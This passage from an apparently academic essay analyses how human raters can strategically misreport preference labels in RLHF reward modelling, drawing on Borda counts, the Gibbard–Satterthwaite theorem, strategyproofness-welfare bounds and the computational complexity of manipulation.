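The developer now serves B, her favourite. One false label would only have tied A and B at 10 wins each, so she needs both false labels unless the developer breaks ties in favour of B.

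Every rater, including her, labeled A against B truthfully, and three of the five still prefer A. A also still beats every other response 3 to 2. Her labels contain no cycle and are exactly what an honest rater with the ranking B, C, D, A would have given, so checking each rater's labels for consistency would not expose her.

### How a label on one pair moves the scores for another

A still beats B in 60% of the developer's comparisons after the two false labels. The fitted scores imply 56% with honest labels but only 45% with the false ones. The fit offsets this by overestimating A against C and D, giving it a 65% chance of beating C and a 70% chance of beating D, when the data show 60% for both. The errors cancel, so A's expected wins add up to the 9 it actually won.

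The model has to make errors of this kind because it has only three score differences to adjust for six pairs. It uses a single score for A in every pair that includes A, so a label saying that C beats A lowers A's score and with it the predicted chance that A beats B. If each pair had its own number, the labels on A against C could not affect the prediction for A against B.

This happens even when nobody misreports. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, five people choose between red and blue, and blue wins because three prefer it. Then green is added. The two who prefer red rank green second, and the three who prefer blue rank it last. Red now has 7 pairwise wins, blue has 6 and green has 2, so red ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

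Two of the blue supporters can reverse this by falsely marking green above red. Red then falls to 5 wins, blue stays at 6 and green rises to 4. Misreporting restores the majority's choice in this case, whereas it overturned that choice in the five-rater example.

The result can be much worse if everybody tries it. If each of the five raters moves whichever of A and B she likes less to the bottom of her ranking, A has 8 wins, B has 5, C has 9 and D has 8. The developer then serves C, even though four of the five raters prefer A to C and four prefer B to C. Each rater was trying to hurt the rival of the response she supported, but together they gave C enough wins to beat both A and B.

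The same fit has a different strategic problem on public leaderboards for AI models. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where users compare the outputs of two anonymous models and the site fits Bradley–Terry scores to their votes. If a company submits a second copy of its model, the new comparisons change its competitors' fitted scores, but Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small as the number of votes per pair grows. The company gains mainly because the copy gives it another chance at a lucky score. The voters in their analysis are honest and share the same preferences, so the company exploits noise in the votes rather than disagreement among voters.

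### Exaggerating a weak preference

Under the sampling standard of honesty, where labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, a rater with a weak preference should mark her preferred response only slightly more than half the time. She can increase her influence by marking it every time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that trains a chatbot to help students with college admissions. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and slightly prefer to see something else, but the information matters a great deal to the others.

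For example, suppose 100 raters each label one comparison between a response with the information and one without. For 80 of them, the response without it is ahead by 0.2, so an honest rater in this group picks the response with the information 45% of the time. For the other 20, the response with the information is ahead by 4, so an honest rater picks it 98% of the time. We should expect about 56 of the 100 labels to favour including the information, so the response with it gets the higher score.

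If 13 of the 80 start marking the other response every time, the expected number drops just below 50 and the fit is more likely to favour leaving the information out. If all 80 do it, the number drops to about 20. The average rater is worse off, because the large harm to the 20 outweighs the small benefit to the 80.

The 20 can do little to counter this by exaggerating too. They already mark their preferred response 98% of the time, so always marking it would add only 2 percentage points each. A rater in the larger group can add 45, so the raters who care least can exaggerate the most.

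Misreporting can pay even with only two responses, although a majority vote between two options is strategyproof. An honest voter in a majority vote always votes for the option she prefers, so she has nothing to gain by misreporting. Under the sampling standard, an honest rater sometimes marks the response she likes less, which gives her a reason to misreport by always marking the one she prefers. By the everyday standard, the 80 raters who always mark the response they prefer are honest, and the fit leaves out the information without anybody misreporting. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the everyday standard in their theorem, so in their version the low-income students lose even when every rater is honest.

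With only two responses, a rater can't exaggerate her preference, because her label already counts in full. With more responses, she can exaggerate it through her labels on the other pairs. In the five-rater example, the fifth rater's honest labels give B three wins and A two, while her false labels give B three and A none. The difference grows from one win to three, which has the same effect on the gap between A and B as counting her label on that pair three times.

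The more responses there are, the more she can place between her favourite and its main rival. With ten, she can place up to eight. These can be similar to one another. Halpern and colleagues point out that responses sampled from a language model often include many paraphrases of the same answer. Each paraphrase she falsely marks above the rival takes another win away from it, even though she is in effect repeating the same false claim.

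When labels don't record how strong preferences are, misreporting can also benefit the group. Another example, adapted from Siththaranjan and colleagues, has ten raters. Six of them value A at 10, B at 3 and C at 2. Three value B at 3, C at 2 and A at 0. The last one values C at 2, B at 1 and A at 0. The average value of A is 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and a majority prefers A to each of the others. But B has the highest Borda count, with 13 wins to A's 12, because nine of the ten raters prefer it to C.

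If two of the six raters who love A falsely mark C above B, B falls to 11 wins and the developer serves A. Average utility more than doubles. The honest labels could not record how much A's supporters valued it, and the false labels happened to make up for this. The same false labels would also have led the developer to serve A if those raters had valued it at only 3.1, and the group would then have been worse off than with B.

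### When raters compare some pairs more often than others

The link to the Borda count depends on how the developer chooses the pairs. If some pairs have more comparisons than others, the likelihood equations still hold, but total wins no longer determine the order. A response could have many wins because raters saw it often or because it faced weak opponents, and the fit adjusts for both. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly true for the pool, these adjustments would recover the right scores with enough data, however the developer chose the pairs.

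When raters disagree, the choice of pairs to label can decide which response scores highest. With the three raters whose majorities form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A), all three responses get the same score if each pair is labelled equally often. If each rater instead labels A against B three times, always the same way, and the other pairs once, the fitted scores become about 0.19 for A, 0 for C and −0.19 for B. If the developer repeats B against C instead, B scores highest, although the raters' preferences are unchanged.

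The pooled fit isn't strategyproof even when all raters label the same pairs the same number of times. The fit ignores who gave which label, so if one rater could force any outcome, every other rater could too. Two raters can't force different outcomes at once, so no rater can be a dictator. Gibbard's theorem therefore applies whenever three or more responses can be ranked first and raters may hold any ranking. It implies that, for at least one ranking, some rater has no set of labels that is best whatever labels the others give.

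Raters who can decide how much to label may also be able to influence the result without giving any false labels. In the example with the cycle, a rater who ranks A first benefits when the developer collects more comparisons of A with B. On a platform that lets users choose when to vote, she could give her honest label on that pair many times, and each repeat would raise A's score relative to the others.

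### When the reward model has few features

The Borda result also assumes that the fit can give each response whatever score it likes. A reward model with a linear reward ⟨θ, φ⟩ can't do this, because the developer fits only the weights θ. The same derivation as before then gives one equation for each feature instead of one for each response:

Σ_j W_j φ(j) = Σ_j E_j φ(j)

Here W_j is the number of comparisons that response j won and E_j is the number that the model expects it to win. The totals need to match only after we weight them by the features. If warmth is the only feature, for example, the fit gives the highest score to either the warmest response or the coldest one, even if a moderately warm response wins most of its comparisons.

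Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, confirm that no linear rule of this kind can always reproduce the Borda ranking. The fit can rank a response below one that every rater likes less, or contradict a consistent majority. In a simulation with 2,000 comparisons per pair in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, it did both in every run.

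With warmth as the only feature, the system prefers either warm responses everywhere or blunt ones everywhere, apart from ties. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply to two outcomes, but a rater can still gain by misreporting. Suppose she labels one pair on the presentation prompt, where she strongly prefers the warm response, and one pair on a coding prompt, where she slightly prefers the blunt one. If the difference in warmth is the same in every pair, the sign of the weight depends only on whether more labels favour warm responses or blunt ones.

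Suppose the other raters have given blunt responses one more label than warm ones. Her honest labels cancel out, so blunt responses win on both prompts. If she marks the warm response both times, warm responses win by one label. She then gets a slightly worse answer to the coding question and a much better one to the presentation prompt. Choosing the warm response every time is her best strategy whatever the others do, so this procedure meets Gibbard's definition of straightforward, but it doesn't reward her for labelling honestly. A rater who always prefers warmer responses doesn't face this conflict, because all her honest labels push the weight the way she wants.

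A second feature is enough to bring back the original problem. If three responses don't lie on a straight line when we plot their two features, we can choose weights that produce any differences in their scores. If raters compare only these three, and equally often, the Borda result holds again, and raters have the same opportunities to misreport.

All prompts share the same weights θ, so a label on one prompt can change the scores on others. Each label moves θ in the direction of the winner's features minus the loser's. A strategic rater can therefore misreport on prompts she doesn't care about to change the responses to prompts she does care about, and she gets the most influence from pairs whose features differ a lot. Real reward models usually train the features as well as the weights, which makes a label's effect on other prompts harder to predict, but the scores still share parameters.

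### When a response never loses

If a response wins all of its comparisons, no finite score maximizes the likelihood. Because σ is always less than 1, the response's expected wins stay below its observed wins, and the likelihood keeps rising as the score increases. For a response that never wins, the likelihood keeps rising as the score decreases. The likelihood also has no maximum at finite scores if the responses can be split into two groups such that one group wins every comparison with the other.

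Ge and colleagues handle such cases by accepting any ranking that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on the square of each score, which guarantees a single finite solution and keeps the responses in Borda order. With the penalty and equal counts, a rater therefore has the same reasons to misreport as before. Without the penalty, the order may depend on when training stops. If A and B have both won all their comparisons with C but nobody has compared A with B, the labels don't determine which of the two ranks higher. One false label against A is then enough to rank B above it.

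Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model and discard the size of the majority. The fit then ranks responses by how many of these votes they win, which is the Copeland rule. The fifth rater in the earlier example would not gain by misreporting under this rule, since A wins all three of its votes with or without her false labels. But because A never loses, its score has no finite maximum unless the developer adds a penalty. In other cases, raters could still gain by misreporting, for instance by flipping a close vote to create a cycle.

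When data are sparse, it is normal for a response never to lose. A response that appears in only one comparison has either won or lost every comparison it was in. If a single rater ranks several responses to a prompt, as in InstructGPT, her first choice never loses. A fit with a separate score for every response would then have no finite solution for almost any prompt. Adding a penalty would make the solution finite, but the scores would just reproduce her ranking. She alone would decide the result for that prompt, so she would have no reason to misreport her ranking.

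Developers share a reward model's parameters across all prompts, because separate scores for each prompt would be useless for new ones. Sharing also makes the scores finite, or at least easier to control. But it means that a rater's labels affect the responses to other raters' prompts, and theirs affect the responses to hers. Her honest labels therefore no longer decide the result on her own prompt, and she may do better by labelling it falsely to change what the system does on other prompts.

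## What truthfulness costs: from voting rules to reward learning

The pooled fit ignores who gave which label. A developer could keep each rater's labels apart, estimate what each rater wants, and then combine the results. Kleine Buening and colleagues examine two recent methods that treat raters' preferences separately and show that a rater can still gain by misreporting under both. They then use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to work out how much welfare a developer must give up, in the worst case, to eliminate that incentive.

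In their model, k raters with linear rewards each label a fixed list of pairs. The developer knows the feature map φ but has to estimate each rater's weights θ_i from her labels. Each θ_i may point in any direction, but its Euclidean length can't exceed B. After seeing all the labels, the developer chooses one policy for everybody, aiming to maximize social welfare W.

Write π* for the policy with the highest social welfare and π̂ for the one that training produces. The researchers measure the shortfall in two ways:

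suboptimality = W(π*) − W(π̂)

approximation ratio = W(π̂) / W(π*)

A perfect policy has a suboptimality of 0 and a ratio of 1. The model also covers multi-step tasks, in which raters compare whole sequences of actions, but everything that follows needs only one prompt and one response.

### Fitting each rater separately

Suppose each response has two features, warmth and practical advice. Rater 1 cares only about warmth, so her weights are (1, 0). Rater 2 cares only about advice, so his weights are (0, 1). Response A has features (1/2, 1/2) and response B has (3/4, 0). The developer has enough labels to estimate both raters' weights without error, and serves the response with the highest summed reward. Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes the same choice here, because its deliberately low estimate of welfare matters only when labels are scarce.

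A is worth 1/2 to each rater, or 1 in total. B is worth 3/4 to rater 1 and nothing to rater 2. If both raters are honest, the developer serves A, and rater 1 gets 1/2.

Now suppose rater 1 labels as if her weights were (1, −1), so she appears to dislike practical advice. A seems to be worth 0 to her, while B still seems to be worth 3/4. The totals become 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B, so the developer serves B. Rater 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but rater 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, and social welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

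To produce this report, rater 1 has to change her labels on pairs that differ in advice. If two responses are equally warm but one scores 1 point higher on advice, she would honestly pick each half the time, but she instead has to pick the one with less advice about 73% of the time.

As in the Pell Grant example, a rater can gain by exaggerating even with only two responses, here because the developer adds up how strongly raters feel. Rater 1 prefers B by 1/4 and rater 2 prefers A by 1/2. The false report makes rater 1's preference look like 3/4, which is enough to outweigh rater 2's.

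The developer could try to prevent this by rescaling every rater's weights to length 1. Rater 1 could not then report (1, −1), which has length 1.41, but she could report (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. A would seem to be worth −0.1 to her and B 0.45. The totals would be 0.4 for A and 0.45 for B, so B would still win.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, maximizes the worst-off rater's reward instead of the sum of rewards. Suppose the responses and rater 1 stay the same, but rater 2 cares equally about warmth and advice, with weights (1/2, 1/2). A is worth 1/2 to both raters, while B is worth 3/4 to rater 1 and 3/8 to rater 2. The worst-off rater does better under A, so the method selects A. If rater 1 reports weights of (1, −1), A appears to be worth nothing to her, and the method switches to B.

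The switch is complete only if the policy must always give the same response. If the policy may choose at random, MaxMin-RLHF serves B with probability 4/7, which makes both raters appear equally well off. Rater 1 then gets about 0.64, still more than the 1/2 she gets by reporting honestly. A rule that favours the worst-off gives raters a reason to look worse off than they are, and rater 1 can do better still by reporting (1/2, −1/2). A then seems to be worth 0 to her and B only 3/8, so she never looks better off than rater 2, and the method serves B every time.

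### How much damage one rater can do

Rater 1's lie in the two-rater example reduced the group's welfare by a quarter. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which a single rater eliminates nearly all of the group's welfare under Pessimistic Social Welfare.

This version has five raters and three features: practical advice, warmth and emoji. Rater 1 cares only about warmth and the other four care only about advice, each with a weight of 1. Response A has features of about (0.9999, 0, 0), so it is almost entirely advice. Response B has features of about (0, 0.01, 0.99995), so it has a trace of warmth and many emoji, which no rater cares about. The limit B on the length of a rater's weights is 4.

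If everybody is honest, the developer serves response A. It is worth almost 1 to four raters and nothing to rater 1, so social welfare is about 0.8. If rater 1 instead labels as if she put a weight of 4 on emoji and cared about nothing else, response B's total rises to 3.9998, just above A's 3.9996, and the developer serves B. Rater 1 gains 0.01, each of the others loses almost 1, and social welfare drops to 0.002.

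The same construction works for any number of raters and any small gain to the liar, so the ratio can be as close to 0 as we like. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe this in their published abstract as "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare". They define social welfare as the average of the raters' utilities, but their proof uses the sum, which gives a loss of almost the full range of possible rewards. Averaging divides that loss by k, the number of raters, and leaves the ratio unchanged.

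The case also depends on rater 1 being able to claim a preference as strong as those of the other four raters combined. If the developer rescaled all weights to length 1, she couldn't outweigh the others with any report. Rescaling therefore limits the damage here but doesn't make the procedure strategyproof.

### From a reward learner to a voting rule

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any strategyproof way of combining the raters' rewards must sacrifice performance, because anyone who had a strategyproof reward learner could use it to run elections.

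We can turn an election with k voters and m candidates into a reward-learning problem with one prompt and one response for each candidate. The features are one-hot, so the first response has the features (1, 0, 0, …), the second has (0, 1, 0, …), and so on. Each of a rater's weights is then her utility for the corresponding response, and she can have any utilities within the limit B.

Each voter becomes a rater, and her ranking determines her utilities:

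- her first choice is worth 1
- her second choice is worth 1 − δ
- her j-th choice, for j greater than 2, is worth δ(m − j)

Here δ is a small positive number. With four responses and δ = 0.01, the utilities are 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0. They match the ranking as long as δ is less than 1/(m − 2), which keeps the second choice above the third. Every rater likes her top two responses almost equally and places very little value on the rest.

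The voting rule f takes the voters' rankings, converts them into utilities, gives the learner the labels that honest raters with those utilities would produce, and returns the response that the learner serves. Sampled labels would make the result partly random, so suppose that the learner has enough of them to know the reported utilities exactly, and that its policy always gives the same response. (Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bound to policies that use chance, with the help of another theorem by Gibbard.)

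If the learner is strategyproof, so is f. Suppose a voter could get a result she prefers from f by submitting a false ranking. Then a rater with the utilities that go with the voter's true ranking could label as if she had the utilities that go with the false one. The learner would serve the same response that f returns. The rater would prefer this response too, because her utilities follow the order of the true ranking, so the learner would not be strategyproof.

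The theorem also requires at least three attainable outcomes. Suppose there are four responses and f can return only C or D. If all raters rank A first and B second, then C and D are worth at most 0.01 to each of them, whereas A is worth 1, so the learner loses at least 99% of the possible welfare. The same argument works for any other pair of responses if all raters rank the remaining two on top. An early version of the proof assumes at least four raters at this step, but the argument needs four responses instead.

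A vote between two fixed responses therefore doesn't protect raters if both responses are bad. A learner that avoids this loss must have at least three attainable outcomes on these problems, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, f is a dictatorship.

### The cost of a dictator

Suppose rater 1 is the dictator and ranks the responses A, B, C, D. The other four raters all rank them B, C, D, A. With δ = 0.01, the utilities are as follows.

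| Response | Worth to rater 1 | Worth to each of the other four | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.99 | 1 | 0.998 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.794 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

The learner has to serve A because it is the dictator's favourite. Social welfare is then 0.2, whereas B would have given 0.998, so the learner loses about four-fifths of the best possible welfare.

With k raters, A is worth 1 to the dictator and 0 to the others, so its social welfare is 1/k. B is worth 1 − δ to the dictator and 1 to each of the k − 1 others, so its social welfare is (k − δ)/k. This gives

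suboptimality = (k − δ)/k − 1/k = (k − 1 − δ)/k

approximation ratio = (1/k) / ((k − δ)/k) = 1/(k − δ)

We can make δ as small as we like, and as it shrinks, the suboptimality approaches (k − 1)/k and the ratio approaches 1/k. With five raters, these limits are 4/5 and 1/5, so in the limit the learner's policy does a fifth as well as the best one. With two raters it does half as well, and with a hundred raters it does a hundredth as well.

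If every rater values her favourite response at 1 and no response below 0, training on one rater's preferences achieves at least 1/k of the best possible social welfare. That rater alone contributes 1/k to social welfare, and no policy can achieve more than 1. For raters of this kind, a developer who requires strategyproofness and a deterministic policy can't get a better guarantee than 1/k, however sophisticated the learner is.

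The learner can't overrule the dictator, rater 1, even though she barely prefers A to B. Suppose the learner served B in the case above but served A if she reported that B was worthless to her. She would then falsely report that B was worthless. To remove this reason to lie, the learner has to serve A when she reports honestly, so it can never make use of her near-indifference.

### Allowing a small gain

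Rater 1 would gain only 0.01 from this lie. As δ shrinks, the loss in welfare approaches (k − 1)/k while the gain from lying approaches zero. The bound therefore depends heavily on the requirement that no rater ever gain anything by lying.

If we allow very small gains, we can avoid almost all of the loss on the problems used in the proof. Suppose the developer counts each rater's top two responses as approvals and serves the response with the most approvals, breaking ties in favour of the earlier letter. In the table, B gets five approvals, C four and A one, so the developer serves B.

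A rater can sometimes gain by misreporting under this rule. If A and B are tied, a rater who ranks A first and B second can withhold her approval from B so that A wins, but she gains only 0.01. She can never move the result from one of her bottom two responses to one of her top two. If one of her bottom two wins when she reports honestly, she has already approved both of her top two, so a false report can only take approvals away from them or add approvals to her bottom two. No rater can therefore gain more than 0.01, which makes the rule ε-strategyproof with ε = 0.01 on these problems. Its social welfare is also never more than 0.01 below the best possible.

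This doesn't give developers a general solution, because real raters don't all divide responses into two they like and two they don't. A rater who values four responses at 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 could gain much more by withholding an approval. But it does mean we can't use the 1/k bound to measure what we must give up to make misreporting unattractive. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, 2026) likewise proposes an axiom, population-bounded manipulability, that limits manipulation instead of requiring that nobody can ever gain from it.

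### A worst case that more data cannot improve

In an early version of their abstract, Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote that any strategyproof algorithm must perform k times worse than the optimal policy. In the published version, they added "in the worst case". The addition matters because the proof uses a case in which the other k − 1 raters all agree with each other and rank the dictator's favourite last.

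A dictatorship usually does better when preferences are more mixed. Suppose the five raters in the earlier example, where two false labels changed the winner, each value their choices, from first to last, at 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Response A gives the highest social welfare, about 0.73. If either of the first two raters is the dictator, the developer serves A and loses no welfare. The fifth rater would choose B, which gives 91% of the highest welfare. The fourth would choose C, which gives 45%, and the third would choose D, which gives 36%. Even the lowest of these figures is well above the 20% in the bound.

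A developer can make a bad case less likely by choosing a dictator who is typical of the users. But the choice must not depend on what the raters report, or they would have a reason to misreport in order to be chosen.

Collecting more labels doesn't reduce the worst-case loss. When raters are honest, the loss from estimation errors typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a hundred times as many labels cut it to a tenth. No method can improve on that rate in this setting, according to Kleine Buening and colleagues, but enough labels can make the loss as small as the developer likes. The loss in the worst-case bound doesn't come from estimation errors. In the reduction, the learner has to serve A even though it is given every reported utility exactly.

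Adding raters makes the bound worse, whereas in ordinary statistics a larger sample gives a better estimate of what people want. A dictatorship uses only one rater's preferences, so each new rater is another person whose preferences may be ignored.

### What the one-hot features rule out

The reduction uses one-hot features so that raters can hold any ranking of the responses. With warmth as the only feature, they could hold only two rankings, too few for the theorem to apply. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by restricting the features and using a rule based on medians.

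The features don't have to be one-hot. If no response's features are a weighted sum of the other responses' features, we can produce any utilities for those responses by choosing the right weights, although the weight vector may have to be longer than the limit B. Reward models with many features could easily satisfy this condition for a handful of responses.

The assumption that the system can give only those responses is harder to justify. With one-hot features, no response can combine what raters value in two others. Suppose we add a fifth response, E, to the table, with features (1, 1, 0, 0), which combines what raters value in A with what they value in B. It is worth 1.99 to rater 1 and 1 to each of the others. Rater 1 now prefers E to A, so a learner that follows her preferences chooses E. The loss disappears because E also gives the highest social welfare of the five responses.

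Language models can often produce such compromises. An answer to the person panicking about a presentation can be warm and contain a plan. Some disputes have no compromise, for example when one rater wants the system to answer a question and another wants it to refuse. The bound is more relevant to such prompts.

### How the ratio depends on the scale

The figure of 1/k also depends on where we put the zero point of utility. If we add 1 to every number in the table, A's social welfare becomes 1.2 and B's 1.998, so the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.6. This doesn't change the raters' preferences or their labels, because the Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences in utility. A developer therefore can't learn from the labels which ratio is right. The suboptimality is 0.798 in both cases, which makes it the more meaningful measure.

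Both measures depend on how we compare one rater's utilities with another's. Suppose rater 1 feels ten times as strongly as the table shows, so that A is worth 10 to her and B 9.9. A's social welfare is then 2 and B's is 2.78, so the dictatorship achieves 72% of the maximum welfare. If she feels only a tenth as strongly as the table shows, it achieves about 2%. The bound of 1/k is therefore an upper limit on what a strategyproof learner can guarantee. If the dictator may have much less at stake than everyone else, the guarantee falls towards zero.

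Under the sampling standard of honesty, a rater's consistency is used in the social welfare calculation as a measure of how much she would benefit. A rater who always marks A over B therefore appears to care more than one who wavers, though she may only be more decisive or have paid more attention.

### Compared with what?

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe their result as a fundamental trade-off between truthful labelling and social welfare. The bound compares a strategyproof learner with the best possible policy, which a developer could compute only by knowing the raters' true utilities. A developer with a manipulable learner and strategic raters doesn't know those utilities either.

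In the emoji example, rater 1's lie got her favourite response served and reduced social welfare from 0.8 to 0.002. The result would have been the same if the developer had made her the dictator. If any of the other four raters had been the dictator, the developer would have served the response full of advice, and welfare would have stayed at 0.8. A dictatorship, which is strategyproof, would therefore have done better than the manipulable learner with four of the five possible dictators and no worse with the fifth.

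When several raters misreport, the developer may end up with no useful information. In the two-rater example, rater 2 can answer rater 1's false report of (1, −1) by reporting (−1, 1). The weights then cancel, so every possible response has a total of zero. The bound for strategyproof learners doesn't cover how a manipulable learner performs when raters misreport like this.

Ordinary training may also fall short of the best policy when everybody is honest, as it did with the ten raters whose Borda winner was B. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that it isn't clear that standard alignment methods satisfy users even on average. A developer who gives up strategyproofness therefore doesn't automatically gain the missing (k − 1)/k. The gain depends on how well the manipulable method combines honest labels, how often raters can find a misreport that benefits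 them, and how much their misreports harm the others.

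## How often a misreport pays and how hard it is to find

Raters may have few opportunities to gain by misreporting, and they may not notice the ones they have. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem settles neither point.

Suppose three raters each rank three responses, A, B and C, and the developer serves the Borda winner, breaking ties alphabetically. The first rater could gain by misreporting in 20 of the 6³ = 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 9%.

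### Lower bounds for every rule

Several teams have proved lower bounds on how common such opportunities are under any rule, assuming that all rankings are equally likely and that raters' rankings are independent. The bounds depend on how much a rule differs from the theorem's exceptions, because a rule that follows a dictator at all but one combination of rankings may be manipulable at almost none of them. We measure this difference by d, the share of combinations at which we would have to change the outcome to turn the rule into one of the exceptions.

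Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, consider the chance that a randomly chosen false ranking gets a rater a result she prefers. Summed over all raters, these chances are at least C·d^6, where C is an extremely small constant. If the rule is neutral, meaning it treats all responses alike, the bound improves to C′·d^2, with a more reasonable constant. Neither bound depends on the number of raters n, so for a given d, at least one rater's chance shrinks no faster than 1/n.

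For neutral rules with m ≥ 4 responses, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, prove that the share of combinations at which some rater could gain is at least

d^2 / (10^4 · n^3 · m^30)

Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, cover every rule with three or more responses, at the price of a much smaller bound:

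d^15 / (10^39 · n^67 · m^166)

Neutrality is a stronger condition than it sounds. A rule that breaks ties alphabetically isn't neutral. A search engine in child-safe mode, an example from Mossel and Rácz, isn't neutral either, because some pages can't come first whatever the votes. A developer who blocks certain responses regardless of their scores breaks neutrality in the same way.

The bounds are too small to use as estimates. With five raters and four responses, the bound for neutral rules is below one in 10^24, but there are only about 8 million combinations of rankings, so it adds nothing to the original theorem. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds aren't tight and that they didn't try to optimise them. They wanted to show that the share shrinks no faster than a power of n and m, since an exponential decline would have made manipulation negligible in any large election.

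Real raters' rankings are not uniformly random. Friedgut and colleagues point out that no such theorem could hold for every distribution of rankings, since some distributions produce only combinations of rankings in which nobody can gain by misreporting. If nearly all raters agree that one response is best, a single false ranking will rarely change the result.

### One rater and a coordinated group

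Suppose n raters have ranked four responses at random. Another rater's true ranking is B, A, C, D, which puts B 1 point ahead of A on her ballot. The false ranking B, C, D, A would put B 3 points ahead. If C and D cannot win and ties go to A, her false ranking changes the winner from A to B only when A leads B by 1 or 2 points on the others' ballots.

That lead varies at random with a standard deviation of about 1.8√n points. With 100 other raters, the standard deviation is 18 points and the chance that A leads by 1 or 2 is about 4%. With 10,000, they are 183 points and about 0.4%. Multiplying the number of raters by 100 therefore divides her chance by 10. Friedgut and colleagues give the same rate, 1/√n, as an upper limit for plurality voting, where each voter's first choice gets one point.

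Her chance falls much faster if the others favour A on average. Suppose A leads by an average of 0.1 points per rater. With 10,000 raters we expect a lead of 1,000 points, and random variation will almost never reduce it to 1 or 2.

If a rater doesn't know how the others have labelled, her expected gain from misreporting can't exceed this chance multiplied by how much more she values B than A. For a single rater among thousands, the gain may be too small to be worth the effort. But a small chance doesn't make the procedure ε-strategyproof for a small ε, since the others' reports might put A exactly 1 point ahead.

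A group can overcome a much larger lead. Each member who honestly ranks B just above A can take 2 points off A's lead by misreporting, so about 500 raters, or 5% of the total, could eliminate the lead of 1,000 points. The share would still be about 5% with ten million raters. If opinion is evenly divided, only about 92 raters out of 10,000 could overturn a lead of 183 points. The raters may not need to communicate if each can see that A is B's main rival.

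### How one rater can find a misreport

A rater comparing ten responses has about 3.6 million rankings to choose from. She doesn't need to try them all. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, describe a greedy procedure that finds a ranking that makes a chosen response win, if there is one:

1. Put the chosen response first.
2. In the next place, put any remaining response that can go there without overtaking the chosen one.
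3. Repeat until the ranking is complete. If no response fits, the chosen response can't win.

With ten responses, this takes at most about 100 checks. In the earlier example with five raters, the other four raters' labels give A 9 wins, B 7, and C and D 4 each. The fifth rater ranks B first, which brings it to 10. Ranking A second would bring it to 11, and ranking it third would tie it with B, so she ranks C second, D third and A last, which gives the same labels that made B win before.

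The procedure always finds a ranking that makes B win if one exists. Suppose it gets stuck even though some ranking P would make B win. Of the responses it hasn't placed, take the one that P ranks highest. P ranks all the other unplaced responses below it, so it gets at least as many points in P as it would in the next free place. Since B still wins under P, this response could have gone in that place without overtaking B, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure was stuck.

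The same procedure works for the Copeland rule, so taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting doesn't make misreports harder to find. But Bartholdi and colleagues found a rule that is hard to manipulate even when only one voter misreports. It breaks ties under the Copeland rule by adding up the scores of the opponents each candidate beat, a method that chess federations have used.

These results assume that the manipulator knows how everybody else voted. Under the Borda count, she only needs to know each candidate's total score from the other votes. A rater in RLHF would usually have to guess these totals, and if she guesses wrong, her misreport can backfire, for instance by electing a response she falsely moved up.

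### Why two manipulators have a harder problem

Suppose the honest ballots give A 5 points, B 4, C 3 and D 0. Two manipulators want D to win, and ties go to D. If both rank D first, it gets 6 points, so it wins only if they give A at most 1 point, B at most 2 and C at most 3. Their second, third and fourth places are worth 2 × (2 + 1 + 0) = 6 points in total, so they must give A, B and C exactly these maximums. The rankings D, B, C, A and D, C, A, B do this, so all four responses tie on 6 points and D wins.

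They miss this solution if they build the rankings one at a time. The first manipulator would rank the rivals in reverse order of strength, D, C, B, A, which leaves A, B and C on 5 points each. If the second manipulator then puts any of those three second, that rival finishes on 7.

With many responses, finding two rankings whose points add up to the right totals is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) proved the NP-completeness result for two manipulators in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*. Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger proved it independently in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard* and showed that three honest votes are enough to make the problem hard.

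Menton and Singh describe the result as covering two or more manipulators, which is more than the proofs show. Betzler and colleagues needed an unproven conjecture to extend theirs to larger groups of a fixed size, and *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) still lists the case of more than two manipulators as open.

### Why this hardness protects developers so little

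NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Betzler and colleagues prove it by constructing elections in which the allowances for many candidates have no slack, and they concede that realistic elections are unlikely to look like this. They also note that the problem becomes hard only as the number of candidates grows. With four responses there are 24 rankings, so two manipulators can try all 576 pairs.

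Approximate methods work well even with many candidates. Building the rankings one at a time, as in the example, needs at most one more manipulator than the minimum. Davies and colleagues tested a better method on 32,502 elections with random votes and 4 to 128 candidates. It found the smallest possible group of manipulators in 99% of them and did as well when the votes were correlated.

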